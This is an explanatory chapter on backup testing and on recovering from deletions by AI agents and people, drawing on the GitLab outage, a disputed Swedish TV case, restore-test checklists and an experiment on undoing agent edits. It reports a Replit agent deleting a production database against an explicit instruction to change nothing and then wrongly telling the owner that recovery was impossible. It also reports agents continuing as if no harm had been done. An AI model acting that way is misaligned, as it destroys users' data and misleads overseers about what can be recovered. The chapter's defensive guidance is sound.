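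The log has to go back at least to when the damage began. Kutscher warns that the standard 90 days of logs can't show how a 400-day intrusion began. They also wouldn't show what the chain's agent did on 1 March. The agent also needs its own login, so that anyone reading the log can tell its changes from an employee's.

Without a log, the chain can still identify the agent's changes by comparing the last clean backup with the first damaged one. If it has daily copies, it can find the first damaged one by checking a record known to be wrong in the middle copy, then repeating the check in the half where the damage must have begun. Ninety copies take at most seven checks. Consecutive daily copies differ by only one day's work, so the agent's changes should stand out. Tiering has the further disadvantage that monthly copies mix those changes with a month of legitimate edits.

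Wrong values also cause errors in other records. The chain may have used a wrong birth date to work out an age discount or match a guest to a loyalty account. Repairing the dates from the old backup doesn't correct those results, so the chain has to recalculate them too.

Google Music used several sources to recover tracks that a faulty program had deleted from users' collections. According to Google, engineers switched off the program, then ordered more than 5,000 backup tapes from offsite storage. They recovered 436,223 tracks from tape within about a week without changing the rest of users' collections. The program had deleted another 161,000 tracks before Google backed them up. Most of those were purchased or promotional tracks that Google could replace from its store, and it recovered the others by having users' devices upload them again.

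## Restoring after an agent's mistake

Google could recover the deleted music tracks because its tapes were readable and its engineers knew which ones to order. A company that has never tried to restore a backup doesn't know whether its backups are readable or how long finding the right one would take. The 0 in 3-2-1-1-0 stands for testing restores in advance.

### How GitLab ran out of backups

On 31 January 2017, engineers at GitLab were repairing a replica of the GitLab.com database, which needed an empty data folder on the replica. At about 23:30, one of them ran the delete command on the main server by mistake and stopped it a second or two later, after about 300 gigabytes had been deleted. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes what the engineers found when they looked for a copy to restore.

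| Copy | What the engineers found |
|---|---|
| Nightly export to Amazon S3 | An empty bucket, because the export program was for an older version of the database and stopped with an error |
| Azure disk snapshots | None, because nobody had turned them on for the database servers |
| Replica | No data, because the engineers had emptied it during the repair |
| Daily snapshot for the test environment | A working copy almost 24 hours old |
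| Snapshot made by hand that afternoon | A working copy about six hours old |

The export job sent emails when it failed, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the required authentication. GitLab doesn't explain why the bucket had no older exports, but it deleted old ones automatically, so the last good export had probably expired.

An engineer had made the afternoon snapshot only because an unrelated experiment needed fresh data. Copying the data back took about 18 hours because the test environment ran on cheap, slow disks. GitLab lost about six hours of changes to its database, including an estimated 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The code survived because GitLab stored it separately, and GitLab later used it to recreate the lost projects in a basic form.

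GitLab concluded that nobody had tested the backups because no one was responsible for doing so. Its planned improvements included automated restore tests and an owner for the safety of its data.

### The lost season of The Challenge

In October 2026, a failed backup forced a Swedish production company to re-edit a whole season of television. The broadcaster TV4 had planned to show *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition, from 22 November. The newspaper Aftonbladet then reported, citing sources, that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to the server holding the finished edit, and that the agent had deleted the project. That first report, summarised by Örn (2026) in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, put the loss at many hundreds of days of work. TV4 confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it did not know of the AI claim.

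TV4 then investigated and concluded that a person had deleted the show by mistake, with no AI involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). Programme director Mia Lindqvist told Aftonbladet that a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so TV4 mainly lost time, and it moved the premiere to 2027.

The cause remains disputed. TV4's version comes from an investigation, but the press reports don't give enough detail for an outsider to check it, and they don't identify Aftonbladet's sources. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) retells the AI version as fact under a subheading that gives TV4's explanation. Anyone counting agent incidents should leave this one out or mark it as unconfirmed.

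The failed backup would have mattered just as much whether a person or an agent deleted the edit. TV4 hasn't said how the backup failed. A trial restoration a week earlier might well have exposed the problem while the original edit still existed.

### What a restore test must show

A message that last night's backup job succeeded shows only that a program finished without reporting an error. A restore test rebuilds the data on a spare system and checks whether the business could use it. The hotel chain might run these checks:

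| What the test must show | The hotel chain's check | A fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The copy is readable | Restore all of it, using the real encryption key | An empty bucket or a deleted key |
| The copy is complete | Compare row counts and totals for every table with figures recorded at backup time | A new table that nobody added to the backup job |
| The copy is recent | Find the newest booking in it | A job that keeps uploading the same old export |
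| The application runs on it | Start the booking software, find a guest and make a test booking | A missing settings file |
| Someone without the lost systems can restore it | Give a colleague a clean laptop and the printed instructions | Instructions or passwords stored in the account that the agent deleted |

Running the application on restored data needs care because it may email real guests or charge their cards. For a similar reason, GitLab removed the webhooks, which are automatic messages to customers' other systems, from its test copy. When that copy had to become the production database, GitLab needed to retrieve the webhooks from a second copy of the snapshot. A copy can therefore pass every test of the database and still lack something that customers need.

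The person who tests a restoration without the lost systems should be someone who doesn't normally do restorations. An expert fills gaps in the instructions from memory and may be on holiday when the agent makes its mistake. The tester should also time the work. GitLab's disks moved data at roughly 60 megabits a second, which a trial copy of a few gigabytes would have shown before the outage.

The interval between restore tests needs to be shorter than the backup retention period. Suppose an organization keeps backups for 30 days but tests one only every 90 days. If backups silently start failing just after a test, the last good copy expires 30 days later, and the organization could then go 60 days without a usable backup before the next test reveals the failure. With monthly tests and 90-day retention, the next test would reveal it while about two months of good copies remained.

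### Grigorev's nightly test

Before the deletion at DataTalks.Club, Grigorev had never fully tested restoring his database. He has since automated a test, which alexeyondata describes:

1. At 02:00, AWS makes its regular automated backup.
2. At about 03:00, a small program creates a new database from that backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes.
3. A second program counts the rows in one table, with a query such as `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM email`.
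4. If the query works, the program stops the new database but doesn't delete it.
5. The program deletes the database it restored the night before.

Grigorev gives two reasons for this. The test shows every day that AWS can restore the backup, and it leaves him with a recent copy that he can start if production fails. While the copy is stopped, he pays for storage but not for computing. A separate database that Terraform doesn't manage would also have survived the `terraform destroy` command that deleted the original.

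The row count shows only that the restored database starts, accepts a login and contains a readable table called email. An empty table would also pass unless the program compares the count with an expected number, and Grigorev doesn't mention a comparison. The count can't detect wrong values, such as swapped birth dates, or missing rows in any other table, including the one with 1.9 million course answers. It also can't show whether the backup is a week old or whether the website can use it.

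A few more queries would cover much of this. For the hotel chain, they might be:

```sql
SELECT MAX(created_at) FROM bookings;
SELECT COUNT(*), SUM(amount) FROM payments
WHERE paid_on >= '2026-02-01' AND paid_on < '2026-03-01';
```

The first gives the time of the newest booking, which should be a few minutes before the backup. The second gives the number and total value of February's payments, which shouldn't change once the accountants have closed the month. A program can compare both with figures stored outside the database.

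Grigorev's test also covers only AWS's automated backups. The copies he keeps in S3 need a separate test, since they matter most if somebody deletes the database and the automated backups again. The nightly program has permission to delete databases, so a mistake in a name could make it delete the wrong one. Its permission should cover only databases with a tag that the production database doesn't have.

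### Why the agent should not judge the damage

In July 2025, an AI agent deleted Jason Lemkin's production database and told him he couldn't recover it, but he then did. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an app with Replit, whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. He had told the agent to change nothing. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

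Replit has a rollback function that returns an app to an earlier state. According to Lemkin's posts, reproduced by LatestLY, the agent told him that a rollback wouldn't work and that all versions of the database were gone. He tried it anyway and got the data back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already said that a rollback includes database changes.

The agent's wrong answer about recovery doesn't show intent to deceive, though SaaStr describes it as lying, because a model can answer confidently without checking anything. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin himself thought the agent might not have known what recovery options existed, and that he said he would now challenge such an answer. Replit responded to the incident by separating development databases from production ones and improving its rollback system.

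Claude also wrongly told Baude that his files could not be restored, though it reportedly suggested Dropbox too, and that suggestion worked. An owner can reasonably ask an agent where other copies might be, but should use the provider's documentation, the backup account and support staff to check whether those copies exist.

An agent could just as easily make the opposite mistake and report a successful restoration when half the tables are missing. In the damage reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, agents far more often carried on as if nothing had happened than recognised the harm.

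Letting the agent perform the restoration is even riskier. If it deleted the database because it confused production with a test system, it may still be confused. If an attacker hijacked it, the attacker's instructions may still be in the text it is working from. Restoration also requires permission to read the backups and overwrite production, which access separation is meant to deny to agents. A second agent in a fresh session, with read-only access to the restored copy, could help look for differences, but a person should use fixed queries to check the copy and decide whether it is good enough.

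### The order of a safe restore

Suppose an agent deletes half of the hotel chain's bookings at 16:00 and a receptionist notices at 16:20. The quickest response would be to load last night's backup over the damaged database. That would destroy every booking made since 02:00, including those the agent left alone, and the agent could delete everything again. A safer order is:

1. **Revoke the agent's credentials.** This includes any that it could have found, such as tokens on the same laptop. Temporary cloud credentials can keep working after somebody closes the agent's program, so an administrator has to block those sessions too.
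2. **Preserve the evidence.** The chain saves the agent's session, the cloud provider's activity log and a copy of the damaged database. It also pauses clean-up rules so that good backups don't expire during the investigation. If no backup has survived, it contacts the provider immediately, because the provider may still have a copy that it hasn't erased.
3. **Restore to a separate place.** The chain creates a new database with a clearly different name and no connection to guests' email or card payments. If access to the backups requires several people's approval, somebody should request it during the first step.
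4. **Verify the copy.** The chain runs the same checks as in its restore tests, and confirms from the logs that the backup predates the damage.
5. **Switch over.** The chain copies in the good bookings made since the backup, points the booking software at the new database and keeps the damaged one for a few weeks.

It's usually better to cut off the agent's access and then save the session before closing its window, because closing the window first can lose the record of its commands. But if the agent is deleting files on the computer where it runs, someone should stop it immediately, since revoking a cloud token won't prevent those deletions.

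Recovery work also creates opportunities to delete the wrong thing. While Grigorev waited for AWS, he set up an empty database in preparation, and he later had to be careful to delete that one and not the restored one. After an engineer confused two servers, GitLab planned to change the command prompts on all its servers so engineers could more easily tell which one they were using.

Before reopening its site, GitLab also added 100,000 to every sequence in its database so that new records would not reuse the numbers of lost ones. A database gives each new record the next number in a sequence, and a restoration sets that sequence back. Say the hotel chain's backup ends at booking 50,200 and the agent deleted booking 50,210. Without this step, the chain would give the number 50,210 to a different guest after the restoration, and two people could arrive with the same confirmation number.

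### Undoing a mistake without erasing later work

Work that people do between the mistake and the recovery is easy to lose, as Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, showed in a set of small experiments. Their paper sorts agents' actions into five classes, from those with no effect to those that nobody can reverse, so that a program can decide which ones need a person's approval. They set three requirements for restoring something exactly:

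- A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- The person or program doing the restoration can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

PocketOS and DataTalks.Club fail the second requirement because both needed the provider's staff to restore their data. An incident in which an agent emails guests the wrong prices fails the third, however good the backups are.

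In the file experiment, an agent's tool edited a text file, and in some cases somebody else edited it afterwards. The researchers compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit, trying each on four versions of the file. The first method restored the whole file from a snapshot. The second did the same, but only if nobody had changed the file since. The third was a three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version to remove only the agent's changes.

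| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole snapshot | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restored the original, 4 of 4 | Restored the original, 4 of 4 | Restored the original, 4 of 4 |
| Somebody edited another paragraph | Erased the later work, 4 of 4 | Left the file for a person to review, 4 of 4 | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later work, 4 of 4 |
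| Somebody edited the same line | Erased the later work, 4 of 4 | Left the file for a person to review, 4 of 4 | Left the file for a person to review, 4 of 4 |

These are 36 of the experiment's 48 results. In the other 12, the system couldn't save a copy beforehand, so it withheld the edit.

The database experiments used SQLite, a small database program. In one scenario, the agent's tool created a table and another user added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the tool's action also erased the row in both versions tested. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a check against that state would have passed. A safeguard that first checked for later changes did not delete the table, so the row was kept in both versions.

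The agent's tool recorded a change in Git, the version-tracking program, and a colleague then recorded another. The usual undo command removed the colleague's change from the project's history and left the agent's in place. This happened in both versions tested, although the colleague's file stayed on the disk.

Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge the limits of these results. They chose the scenarios to test particular claims, so the counts don't show how often restorations erase work in real companies. The files and databases were small and artificial, and changes happened one at a time, whereas in a busy system someone may save a record during a restoration. They built the merges and safeguards for the experiments and did not include them in the released program. Restoring an old copy necessarily discards whatever came after it, so the eight losses out of eight are not surprising. The more useful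 finding is that a restoration that loses work can look perfect if the only test is whether the result matches the original.

A restoration therefore has to pass two checks: the agent's change is gone, and other people's later changes are still there. For individual values, a conditional command can do both, and the researchers tested one in SQLite. If an agent changed the price of booking 50,210 from $130 to $120, the hotel chain could run:

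```sql
UPDATE bookings SET price = 130
WHERE id = 50210 AND price = 120;
```

If a receptionist has since agreed a price of $125 with the guest, the command finds no matching row and changes nothing. In the experiments, such commands restored the old value in all four cases where nobody had changed the row again, and kept the newer value in both cases where somebody had.
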